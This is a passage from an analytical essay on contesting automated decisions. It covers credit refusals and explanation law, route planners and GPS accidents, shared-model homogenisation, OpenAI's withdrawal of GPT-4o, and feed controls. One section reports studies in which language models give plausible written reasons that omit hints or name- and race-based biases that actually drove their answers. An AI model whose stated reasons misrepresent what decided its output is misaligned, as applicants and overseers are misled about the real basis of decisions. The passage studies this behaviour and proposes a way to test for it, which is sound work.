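Two papers from 2026 build on this difference between recourse and contestability. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that the lender and the applicant cooperate in recourse but are opponents in a contest, where the lender may prefer that the applicant never finds the error. Their example is Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would help only if it happened to mention that ratio. Showing Aisha the record and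 asking whether it is right would be more reliable.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) makes a stronger claim. It separates the decision the bank would make if it knew whether the applicant would repay, the decision her true details justify at the level of risk the bank accepts, and the decision the bank made with its own model and data. The applicant can challenge a refusal that differs from either of the first two. Freiesleben, Meding and König prove that several popular explanation methods can't show her that a refusal differs in this way, even if she has sound intuitions about lending. At most, the methods show that the model is wrong somewhere near her case.

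One of those methods is LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour for cases similar to one person's. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. That is strange enough to suggest that the model makes mistakes for some people like her, but her own refusal could still be correct.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three better kinds of evidence:

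- **Wrong data.** If the applicant proves that the payment was not hers, and the corrected file scores 52, the bank has to reverse the refusal or disown its own model.
- **Disagreement between equally good models.** A developer could have made slightly different choices, such as another random starting point, and ended up with a model that performs just as well overall but approves this applicant. If 30 of 100 such models approve her and 70 refuse, then the chance that a model drawn from that pool decides her case wrongly is at least 30%.
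- **Evidence the model never considered.** The applicant may have signed a contract for a better-paid job, which the formula has no way to count.

The worked score supports part of this argument, because the income counterfactual hides the error and could never prove the refusal wrong. But the attribution puts −20 points on a missed payment, so a woman who has never missed one will see the problem at once. A counterfactual about the missed payment would also reveal it. Huang and Grote draw a useful distinction between evidence good enough to start a review and evidence good enough to overturn a decision. An attribution can be enough to start a review, but overturning the decision requires running a corrected record through the model again. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that errors near a case can be a starting point, but they consider them a weak signal because most models have some.

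Software built for recourse leaves out anything the applicant can't change, such as a missed payment, so it will tend to discard the counterfactual that would have exposed the mistake.

The evidence from disagreeing models is weaker than the paper suggests. The guaranteed chance of error is the smaller of the two shares, so it cannot exceed 50% or show by itself that a refusal was more likely wrong than right. The disagreement is a good reason to have a person review the case, but not to reverse the refusal automatically. This evidence also depends on the data being correct, so it would not help someone whose file wrongly includes a stranger's missed payment.

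A good refusal letter would therefore set out the data as well as the reasons. It would list the income and years at address on file, the date of the missed payment and the company that reported it, and the points each one added or removed. It would also give a change that would lead to approval and a way to dispute the record. Colorado is moving towards this. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data behind an AI refusal and let them correct mistakes. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026).

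### Using a model that people can read

These calculations were easy because the formula is short. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that lenders, courts and hospitals should use readable models like this in the first place. She points out that a separate explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would be equivalent to the black box, and the lender could use it instead. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it can't tell which group she is in.

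A readable model can be a points table like the one above, a short list of if-then rules, or a sum of curves with one curve per factor. With any of these, the lender can explain a refusal by showing the calculation that produced it.

Rudin calls the trade-off between a model's simplicity and its accuracy a myth for data arranged in meaningful columns, which is what most credit files contain. For example, a rule list based only on age, sex and number of past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts. In 2018 the scoring company FICO ran a competition to explain black-box models of loan default. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead and found it about as accurate as the black boxes they tried.

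Lenders have some evidence in favor of machine learning. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster and colleagues compared it with a standard statistical model on millions of US mortgages. Machine learning was modestly better at predicting default, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the switch. Even a modest improvement can be worth a great deal to a large lender, and a more accurate model can also identify borrowers who would repay but whom a cruder one would refuse.

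Neither side of the debate can show for every lender whether a black box performs better than a readable model, but a lender can find out for its own decisions by training a good readable model on the same data and measuring the difference. The existence of many equally accurate models makes it more likely that one of them is readable. Rudin proposed that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs as well, and that is hard to argue with. The decision is more difficult when the black box is slightly better. The lender should then have to state how much better, since it will be asking applicants to accept less reliable explanations in return.

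A readable model would still have refused the applicant because of the stranger's missed payment. A readable model can also be kept hidden, as the state did with the Idaho formula.

### What applicants in Europe can demand

The leading European judgment arose from a phone contract worth €10 a month. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that an Austrian operator refused a customer, CK, because of an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, even though her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the check. The court responsible for enforcing that finding then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the agency had to do.

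In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

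A lender probably could not satisfy that suggestion with one sentence about income, even though the suggestion looks like an endorsement of counterfactuals. The information has to be sufficient for people to exercise their rights, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes. These include the right to contest the decision, and a woman who learns only that she needed 18,000 more can't contest a missed payment she has never heard of.

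The judgment concerns automated decisions under the GDPR, so it does not cover a lender whose staff make a real decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even when a person is involved. Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, according to the text reproduced in *EU AI Act*. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so it will mainly affect cases that the GDPR does not cover.

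It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The AI Act's general start date is 2 August 2026, and nothing in the amended *Article 113* postpones Article 86. But the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. For uses such as credit scoring, they now start on 2 December 2027. (The Omnibus on AI is separate from the proposal to amend Article 22 of the GDPR.) The postponed rules include the article that classifies systems as high-risk, and Article 86 seems to depend on that classification. A lender could therefore argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027. Read literally, though, the law already gives people the right to an explanation, and a cautious lender would comply now.

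### Trade secrets and gaming

One of lenders' two main objections to giving fuller explanations is that competitors could copy the model. Dun & Bradstreet relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law excluded access to information that would endanger a business secret. The European Court of Justice did not accept a blanket exclusion, according to *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, an analysis on datenschutz-notizen. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure. It is a sensible compromise, because a judge can check that a reason is true without publishing the model's weights.

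The risk of copying depends on what the lender reveals. Telling an applicant the three main reasons for her refusal reveals very little, but letting her test the model, as both 2026 papers recommend, reveals more. Huang and Grote want applicants to be able to submit a limited number of their own "what if" cases, with help from a caseworker who knows what to ask. If the bank returned exact scores for the worked formula, four well-chosen queries would be enough to work out its three weights and constant. Yes-or-no answers would reveal less per query. A cap on queries also helps, although a competitor could pool the queries of many applicants. A large model with interactions would take far more effort to copy.

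The other objection is that applicants could game the score, and it is stronger for some factors than for others. If the applicant raises her income to 60,000, she really is better able to repay. She could lie about her income, but the bank needs to check payslips whether or not it gives reasons. Gaming is a problem for factors that are easy to change and have little to do with repayment. For instance, people could keep an old address on file to gain five points a year. Publishing such a factor makes it less useful, which is also a reason to doubt that it belonged in the score. Huang and Grote add that well-off applicants are usually best placed to game the score, so disclosure can widen existing gaps.

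Lenders can reasonably make an exception for fraud checks by showing the exact trigger of an alert to a regulator but not to the applicant. For half a century, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for ordinary credit refusals, and they still rely on scores.

### The Apple Card

A lender's failure to explain its decisions was central to a public dispute in 2019. That November, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said his limit was ten times his wife's. Hansson said customer service staff could only blame the algorithm. Many people concluded that the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, was discriminating against women.

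The New York State Department of Financial Services published the findings of its investigation in March 2021. It examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no unlawful discrimination, whether deliberate or through the effects of a neutral rule. For the complaints it looked into, the bank could identify the reasons for the decision, such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. Spouses who share their money can still have different credit histories, for example when one holds an account and the other is only an authorised user. The regulator did criticise the card's customer service and lack of transparency.

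So the bank could have given reasons to the people who asked, but did not. US law may not have required it to. The duty to state reasons applies when a lender refuses credit or offers much less than the applicant asked for, and it is not clear that either happens to a customer who accepts a card with a disappointing limit.

The case also shows why an individual explanation can't rule out discrimination. From a list of the main reasons for the decision, Hansson's wife could have learned why her limit was low, but not whether women received lower limits than men with similar finances. Finding that out took records on hundreds of thousands of people. Group averages can't rule out discrimination either, because, as Huang and Grote argue, a model that treats groups equally on average can still treat one person differently because of her sex. Part of New York's test covered unequal effects. The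 federal equivalent ended in July 2026, when changes to Regulation B removed liability for neutral rules with such effects.

### When a language model gives the reasons

A lender could also use a language model to write the refusal letter. If a separate formula made the decision and the model only turns the figures into sentences, the letter is easy to check because it must name the same factors, in the same order, with the same numbers. Checking is harder when the model also assesses the application, because the reasons it generates may not reflect what determined its answer.

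*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) shows that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always "A", which pushed the models towards answering "A" on the next question. The models then wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers. Turpin and colleagues reviewed 426 of these explanations, and only one mentioned the pattern.

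Newer models that reason at length before answering did better, but were still unreliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

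In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks ran a test closer to a credit decision. They had language models screen job applicants whose CVs were identical except for names and other signals of race and sex. In realistic settings, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates, and the models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias.

Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, got a more hopeful result in 2025 when they repeated the hint experiment with hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing. The reasoning almost always showed that the model had used the hint. This suggests that written reasoning is fairly trustworthy when a model could not have reached its answer without it. But the influences that matter most in lending, such as a name or a postcode, are simple enough to affect an answer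 without appearing in the reasoning.

These percentages are out of date because lenders now use newer models, but the method works on any model. A lender can take real applications, change one detail that should not matter, such as the name, and run each version many times. If the approval rate changes and the stated reasons never mention the name, the reasons are false. The lender should also change the details that the reasons do mention. If the letter cites a missed payment, but deleting that payment from the file does not change the decision, the letter has given a plausible reason that did not cause the refusal.

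## Offering more than one option in navigation and other recommendations

A refused loan applicant depends on an explanation partly because she has no other option. A driver whose route planner shows three routes can take the coast road she knows without asking why the planner ranked it second. If the planner shows only one route, she depends on whatever its designers decided to measure.

### What a single route leaves out

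A route planner treats the road network as junctions joined by stretches of road. It gives each stretch a weight, usually the estimated travel time, and finds the path with the lowest total. Suppose the quickest route takes 60 minutes, 20 of them on an unlit single-track road, and a main-road route takes 66. A planner that counts only minutes returns the 60-minute route. A driver who finds a minute on the single-track road as bad as a minute and a half elsewhere would count that route as 40 + 30 = 70 minutes and prefer the main road, but someone in a hurry who knows the single-track road well would prefer the quicker route.

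Few drivers could tell the planner whether their preferences call for a weight of 1.5 or 1.2. Picking between two routes on a map is much easier, and it also lets drivers act on reasons the designers never thought of, such as a fear of tunnels.

Such reasons seem to be common. Shanjiang Zhu and David Levinson, in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?* (2015), used GPS to record the routes of Minneapolis–St Paul residents over 8 to 13 weeks. Most people did not take the shortest path, and the standard methods for generating possible routes missed most of the routes they took. A list of alternatives therefore helps, but it can still leave out the route a person would choose.

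### Computing a useful alternative

Asking the software for the second-quickest route does not work. The answer is usually the quickest route with a trivial change, such as leaving the motorway at an exit and rejoining it straight away. Abraham, Delling and colleagues (2010), in *Alternative Routes in Road Networks*, note that a reasonable alternative is probably not among the first few thousand paths. They define an acceptable one by three conditions, where *Opt* is the best route, *P* is the alternative and ℓ is travel time:

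- **Limited overlap.** The time on shared roads, ℓ(*Opt* ∩ *P*), is at most γ × ℓ(*Opt*).
- **Local optimality.** Every piece of *P* up to a length of α × ℓ(*Opt*) is itself the quickest way between its two ends, so the driver never makes a pointless local detour.
- **Bounded detour.** No piece of *P*, including the whole of it, takes more than (1 + ε) times as long as the quickest path between the same two points.

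In their experiments, γ was 80%, and α and ε were both 25%. They measured α and ε only on the detour, the part of the alternative that leaves the best route. If they had measured them on the whole route, the local test would have rejected many sensible alternatives, because a piece a quarter as long as the route can contain an entire short detour, and the best route is quicker between the detour's two ends.

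If the best route takes 60 minutes, an alternative can overlap with it for at most 48 minutes. The other limits depend on the candidate, as these four invented examples show.

| Candidate | Shared with best route | Part replaced | Detour and its limit | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River road | 36 min | 24 min | 28 min (limit 30) | 64 min | Accepted |
| Slip road | 54 min | 6 min | 7 min (limit 7.5) | 61 min | Rejected, too similar |
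| Mountain road | 30 min | 30 min | 40 min (limit 37.5) | 70 min | Rejected, too slow |
| Village loop | 40 min | 20 min | 24 min (limit 25) | 64 min | Rejected, pointless loop |

The river road passes if every piece of it up to 7 minutes long, a quarter of its 28-minute detour, is the quickest way between its ends. The village loop takes just as long overall, but it fails because its local test covers pieces of up to 6 minutes, and it spends 4 minutes going round a village that the direct road crosses in one. Measuring the delay on the detour also means that only a very different route can be much slower than the best one. A route that shares nothing with the best route can take almost 75 minutes, while one that shares 48 minutes must take less than 63.

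Checking every possible path would take far too long, so Abraham and colleagues consider only routes that join the quickest path from the start to a chosen junction with the quickest path from there to the destination. Because each half is the quickest possible, a pointless detour can occur only near the junction, and the software can check for it with one extra route query. It ranks the candidates, favouring short ones with little overlap, and returns the first that passes.

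They tested this on a map of Europe with 18 million junctions, using 1,000 random pairs of start and destination. A thorough search found at least one acceptable alternative for 94.5% of the trips, two for 81.1% and three for 61.6%, but it needed about half a minute per trip. A faster version that ignored unimportant junctions took a fiftieth of a second to find one alternative, and succeeded for 91.3% of trips. It found three alternatives for only 43%. Shorter trips had fewer acceptable alternatives. A planner that shows only one route may therefore have no good second one, and one that always shows three will sometimes have to include a bad one.

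For the driver, the method's main weakness is that it judges all the routes by the same travel times. Three routes can use different roads and still all be unlit or have tolls. Abraham and colleagues point out that a planner could instead search the acceptable routes for the one with the lowest tolls or fuel use. If the planner labels the routes, the driver can then choose between options that differ in something she cares about.

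### When the map is wrong

Labels matter because a longer list can include a dangerous route. In *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (2017), Lin, Kuehl and colleagues studied serious incidents in which satnavs or map apps played a part. No official database existed, so they searched a news archive for English-language reports published since 2010. They found 158 separate incidents, in which 52 people died. Ninety were crashes, 51 of them involving a single vehicle. In another 31, the vehicle got stuck or stranded, which happened more often than expected on dirt roads and in bad weather.

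The researchers could assign a technological cause to 120 incidents. In 64 of these, the map included the road, but details such as its surface, width or bridge heights were missing or wrong. Only five involved a missing or misplaced road. In other words, map companies had been adding roads faster than they added the information drivers need to use them safely.

A further 18 incidents involved route preferences. In earlier research on everyday driving, people had wanted more choice of route, but in these incidents they had too much, because at least one option was dangerous. One Canadian couple picked the "shortest path" option in rural Nevada, which took them onto a little-maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days and the husband died. The label "shortest" was accurate but included no information about the road's condition. Lin and colleagues conclude that a planner should warn people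 when an option crosses unsafe ground, and should take the vehicle and the weather into account.

The study is much better evidence of how navigation fails than of how often it fails, and its counts do not measure how risky navigation apps are. Newspapers prefer to report fatal accidents, which probably inflates the share of deaths, but some fatal accidents leave no evidence that a satnav was involved. Nobody knows how many lives the same devices save by keeping people from getting lost. The 78% share of incidents involving drivers from outside the area is also hard to interpret, because such drivers use navigation more and the reports did not always include where the driver lived.

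Missing information of this kind was central to a death in Hickory, North Carolina. On 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home from his daughter's ninth birthday party through an unfamiliar neighbourhood. According to his family's lawsuit, Google Maps directed him over a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. His car fell about 20 feet into a creek and he drowned. *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge* (Schoenbaum, 2023) reports that the court filing includes emails from a local resident who used the app's "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020 to warn Google about the bridge. Google confirmed two months later that it had received the report and was reviewing it, but the family says it did nothing more.

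Google offered its sympathies and told the Associated Press that its goal was "to provide accurate routing information in Maps", Schoenbaum reported. Two days after the family sued, the news site SFGATE found that the app still sent drivers over the bridge. According to the version carried by Hiru News, the route was gone by that evening. Google did not answer SFGATE's question about the earlier warnings.

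Others besides Google could have prevented the death. State troopers found no barriers or warning signs at the bridge, and the family also sued the companies it holds responsible for the land. Straight Arrow News' *Family sues Google over man's death after he followed Maps' directions* cites a report that barriers had been removed because of vandalism. Showing Paxson a second route might not have saved him, because he would have had no reason to prefer it. He needed a correct map, and the resident's report needed to reach someone who would act on it.

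A similar accident killed three people in Uttar Pradesh, India, in November 2024, when their car fell from an unfinished bridge. Police said Google Maps was running on the driver's phone, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three People Dead After Following Google Maps in India*. This is weaker evidence than the Hickory emails, because the app may have been running without leading the driver onto the bridge. Google told Futurism it was helping the authorities investigate.

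Sometimes a road is sound but dangerous for reasons the route planner does not include in its calculation. Jason and Katharine Zoladz were using Google Maps to drive to Cape Town's airport in October 2023 when robbers attacked them. The Star's *Lawsuit Google Maps sent couple into robbery hotspot in South Africa* (2024) reports that they sued in California, claiming that US and South African officials had warned Google about the route. After a string of such attacks, Google and the city rerouted airport trips away from dangerous areas, according to Cape Town Etc. So a company can choose to include safety in route planning. Doing this everywhere would be harder, because crime data are patchy and steering traffic around poor districts can harm the people who live and trade there. Showing drivers both the original route and the safer one, with the reason for the warning, would let them decide.

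### What a court said about bad directions

In an early ruling in 2011, a state court held that Google owed no duty of care to Lauren Rosenberg, who was hit by a car while following its walking directions along a busy rural highway in Utah. According to Balasubramani's *Injured Pedestrian Can't Sue Google for Providing Faulty Map Information*, the court treated Google as a publisher because anyone who entered the same two addresses would get the same directions. It also thought that the service had great social value and that a duty to warn would oblige Google to investigate every foreseeable hazard, from drunk drivers to dangerous wildlife. Search Engine Land's *Court Says No, You Can't Sue Google For Bad Walking Directions* (2011) reports that the ruling disposed of almost all of Rosenberg's claims against Google.

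The court's worry about unlimited investigation is reasonable, but it applies much less when someone has already reported the exact hazard, because reading and checking a report about one bridge takes far less work than surveying every road in the country. The publisher argument could also weaken as planners tailor routes to individual drivers. A trial court's ruling in one state does not bind courts elsewhere, and Balasubramani suggested that a company selling a GPS service might not get the same treatment.

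### The case for fewer choices

One reason for designers to keep the list short is the idea that too many options put people off choosing at all. In the best-known experiment, from Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper's *When Choice is Demotivating* (2000), shoppers passed a tasting stall with either 24 jams or 6. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of those who stopped there bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

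Later studies often failed to find choice overload. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010) and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between studies. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman examined those differences in 2015 and found that overload was more likely when the options were complex, the decision was difficult and people were unsure what they wanted. A driver comparing routes through heavy traffic in an unfamiliar area meets all of these conditions. But none of this research is a strong argument against offering two or three routes, since even the smaller display in the jam study had six options.

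Distraction is a better reason to limit choice while someone is driving. Among the incidents Lin and colleagues collected, those involving distraction by the device tended to be more serious. Twenty-one of them were fatal, and in five of these the driver was using a feature the journey did not require. One of these drivers killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. A route planner should therefore offer alternatives before the car sets off, and limit any choice during the drive to a single spoken question or tap.

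Some designers argue that few users will bother with extra controls. In The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022), Shneiderman replies that better interfaces can solve this, and the article lists offering multiple suggestions among the simple features that help. Many people will still take the first route shown, so designers remain responsible for the default even when they offer alternatives.

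### Routing for the common good

Sometimes the best route for each driver is not the best for everyone. For example, suppose 1,000 cars travel from a suburb to a city in the same hour. The ring road always takes 40 minutes. The direct road takes 20 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 50 cars that use it.

If each planner minimises its own driver's time, planners will keep sending cars down the direct road until it is no quicker than the ring road. That happens when all 1,000 cars use it and it takes 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. A planner that minimised the average time for all drivers would send 500 cars each way. The direct road would then take 30 minutes and the ring road 40, for an average of 35. Half the drivers would save ten minutes, and nobody would be worse off.

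But this arrangement is fragile if drivers can see both options. Any one driver on the ring road could save almost ten minutes by switching, but if they all switch, the benefit disappears. This is the strongest argument for giving drivers a single route, or at least for hiding some of the faster ones. A robotaxi company could impose the split, since its passengers cannot redirect the car.

How much a real city would gain is less certain. *Understanding Congested Travel in Urban Areas* (Serdar Çolak, Antonio Lima and Marta González, 2016) modelled morning traffic in five cities using billions of mobile phone records, and found that routing with only a moderate weight on the common good significantly reduced total travel time. *How Routing Strategies Impact Urban Emissions* (Giuliano Cornacchia and colleagues, 2022) found in simulations that emissions were worst when either all vehicles or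 none followed a navigation app, and lower when about half followed it and the rest varied their routes somewhat at random. These model results support spreading drivers over several roads rather than giving everyone the same route, but that can be done without giving each driver a choice.

Google's approach to emissions is a compromise between choosing for drivers and letting them choose. In 2021 it announced that Maps would default to the route with the lowest carbon footprint when that route took about as long as the fastest one. When it was much slower, the app would show both so that drivers could compare them. The default therefore adds little time to a trip, and drivers decide for themselves whether to accept a longer delay. A city could handle congestion in the same way, by asking drivers for a few extra minutes, explaining why, and rotating who gets the slower route. Secretly sending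 some drivers on a slower route while calling it the fastest would be lying to them.

### When every provider gives the same answer

A driver who distrusts one app can install another, although both may have the same owner, as Google Maps and Waze do. Borrowers and job applicants gain less from going elsewhere when firms use the same scores or software. Researchers use the term **outcome homogenisation** for cases where those firms all reject the same person as a result.

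Sharing a model can make it far more likely that every lender wrongly refuses the same person, even if no single decision becomes less accurate. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse a given creditworthy applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model, it is 1 in 10. An auditor who tested each lender separately would find the same 10% error rate in both cases.

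*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that an arbitrary refusal by one firm is not in itself a serious moral wrong, because people can usually try another firm. It becomes one when the same arbitrary rule shuts a person out of a large part of a sector without good reason. On this view, the harm lies in the pattern across firms, so no single firm can detect it from its own records. The argument applies only to arbitrary or mistaken refusals, so someone who could not repay a loan has no complaint if five lenders all refuse it for that reason.

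In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan prove that when every firm adopts the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if that algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own method. When firms judge candidates separately, one can hire a good candidate whom another overlooked.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues measured the effect in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They divided the rate at which every system failed the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. In the lending example, the ratio is 10% divided by 0.001%, or 10,000. They found that training models on the same data reliably made homogenisation worse. The results were mixed for models built on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks.

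A high ratio does not prove that shared technology caused it. Some cases are hard, and five unrelated lenders would all struggle to assess an applicant who has almost no credit history. Comparing models trained on shared data with models trained on separate data is therefore more informative than the ratio alone.

Newer measurements suggest that buying from different suppliers is only a partial remedy. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), by Connor Toups and colleagues, examined commercial systems for classifying text, images and speech. Some inputs were misclassified by every available system, and improvements to one system rarely helped in those cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong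 gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies made them, so the problem may grow as models improve.

A shared algorithm can also benefit applicants, according to *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), in which Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg modelled a whole job market. In their model, sharing an algorithm led employers to select weaker applicants, but it also matched more applicants with their first choice and gave less of an advantage to people who could send many applications. The applicants who lose are the good candidates whom the algorithm underrates, and they lose out with every employer at once.

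For those people, the most useful alternative is a route that does not use the same model. A lender can have staff assess some rejected applicants from bank statements instead of a credit score. Creel and others have also proposed adding some randomness to decisions about scarce opportunities, so that borderline candidates do not lose every time. Randomness is hard to defend to the person who loses the draw, but it is no more arbitrary than a cut-off between two nearly identical scores. A regulator could help by testing the same sample of applications on several firms' systems and counting the applicants every system wrongly rejects.

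### The withdrawal of older ChatGPT models

A provider can also take away alternatives that people already use. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and its other older models from ChatGPT's menu. The new system automatically chose whether to answer quickly or reason for longer. OpenAI had some grounds for the change, since the names in the old menu were confusing and most people never used it.

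Users objected immediately. Some had built their work around a particular model's behaviour, while others were attached to GPT-4o's warmer tone and described losing it as losing a friend. The automatic switch also malfunctioned on launch day, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers only and brought back a manual choice between fast and slower answers. Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, and promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

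When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it kept GPT-5 available to subscribers for three months so that they could compare the two. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and pointed to new tone and warmth settings it had developed in response to users who liked that model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o on schedule, despite renewed protests.

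The 0.1% figure is weaker evidence of low demand than it looks. GPT-4o was no longer the default and free users could not select it, so if the figure covers all users, most of them could not have chosen it. With hundreds of millions of users, even 0.1% is several hundred thousand people. Two weeks is also a short time to rebuild a working routine, though Altman had promised plenty of notice.

On the other hand, OpenAI had a serious reason to retire GPT-4o. In April 2025 it had withdrawn an update that made the model excessively flattering, and several families later sued, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides. A provider that believes a model is harming people should not keep offering it for the sake of choice, even if it is popular. But in its announcement, OpenAI stressed low usage and better replacements. If safety was part of the reason, OpenAI should have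 told users, because that would have helped them decide whether to look for a similar model elsewhere.

The law rarely makes a company keep a second version of its product, although EU rules require the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. A deployer can still voluntarily offer both the old and new versions for a fixed period, announce the end date at the start, and let people export their saved instructions and conversations so that they can try another provider.

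## Letting people influence what a content feed shows

A driver can compare two or three routes for each of her few daily trips, but nobody could choose each of the hundreds of posts a social media feed shows them every day. People who want a different feed need some influence over how the platform picks posts, and most platforms offer buttons such as "dislike" and "not interested" for this. How much a button changes the feed depends on where in the ranking process the platform uses its signal.

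### How a platform ranks a feed

Most large platforms rank posts in four steps, though the details differ. The software first gathers a few hundred or a few thousand candidates from the millions of posts available. A machine-learning model then predicts how the user would react to each one, such as how likely she is to like it and how long she would watch it. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight the company chose and adds the results to get the post's score. Finally, it drops posts she has already seen, spaces out posts by the same author, and shows the rest, starting with the highest-scoring.

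| Step | Controls that enter here |
|---|---|
| Gathering candidates | Following an account, or switching to a feed of followed accounts only |
| Predicting reactions | Likes and dislikes, deleting items from the watch history |
| Weighting and adding | Topic sliders, on platforms that have them |
| Filtering | Blocking an account, muting a word |

Muting a word works at the filtering step, so it removes any post containing that word, however high the post's score. A control at the prediction step can be outweighed by everything else the model has learned about the user. Both kinds of control can appear in the same menu, and the user cannot tell them apart.

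In 2023, Twitter, now X, published the weights it used to rank posts. Each weight was multiplied by the predicted chance that the user would react in that way. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5, and a negative reaction, such as asking to see less of an author, −74. A 1% chance of a negative reaction therefore took 0.74 points off a post's score, more than a certain like would add. Negative reactions are rare, though, and Twitter said it had originally set the weights so that each kind of reaction contributed about equally on average. Because the weights applied to predictions, a user's request to see less of an author affected later posts only as far as it raised the predicted chance of similar reactions.

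### A dislike that does almost nothing

Suppose an invented video app uses this formula:

score = 1 × P(like) + 10 × P(reply) + 0.1 × expected seconds watched

The model estimates that a user has a 0.05 chance of liking a video and a 0.02 chance of replying to it, and predicts that she will watch it for 60 seconds. The video scores 0.05 + 0.2 + 6 = 6.25. She then presses "dislike" on a similar video, and the model halves its estimate of her chance of liking this one. The new score is 0.025 + 0.2 + 6 = 6.225, a fall of 0.4%. Her feed changes only if another video scores between those two numbers.

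Watch time makes up 96% of the score, and the dislike doesn't change that part. A quarter of a second of extra expected viewing would cancel the dislike. If she stays on a video while looking for the dislike button, and the model counts that time as interest, disliking it could move similar videos up in her feed.

The same click could do far more in a different design.

| What the app does after a dislike | Score before | Score after | Fall |
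|---|---|---|---|
| Halves P(like) | 6.25 | 6.225 | 0.4% |
| Halves P(like), in a formula without watch time | 0.25 | 0.225 | 10% |
| Halves P(like) and expected watch time | 6.25 | 3.225 | 48% |
| Filters out similar videos | 6.25 | Not shown | 100% |

Before releasing the button, the builder can find out which row applies by ranking the same candidate videos twice, with and without the click, and counting how many of the top 50 change. Outsiders don't have the model, so they have to experiment on the live platform.

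### Testing YouTube's buttons

The largest such experiment is *Does This Button Work?*, published in 2022 by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. It covered more than 567 million videos and used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension. The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's video thumbnails. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension sent YouTube one of four signals or, for a control group, no signal. Mozilla then compared how often YouTube kept recommending videos similar to the rejected ones.

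Engadget reported how many unwanted recommendations each signal prevented.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented | Still shown, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 57 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
| Not interested | 11% | 89 |

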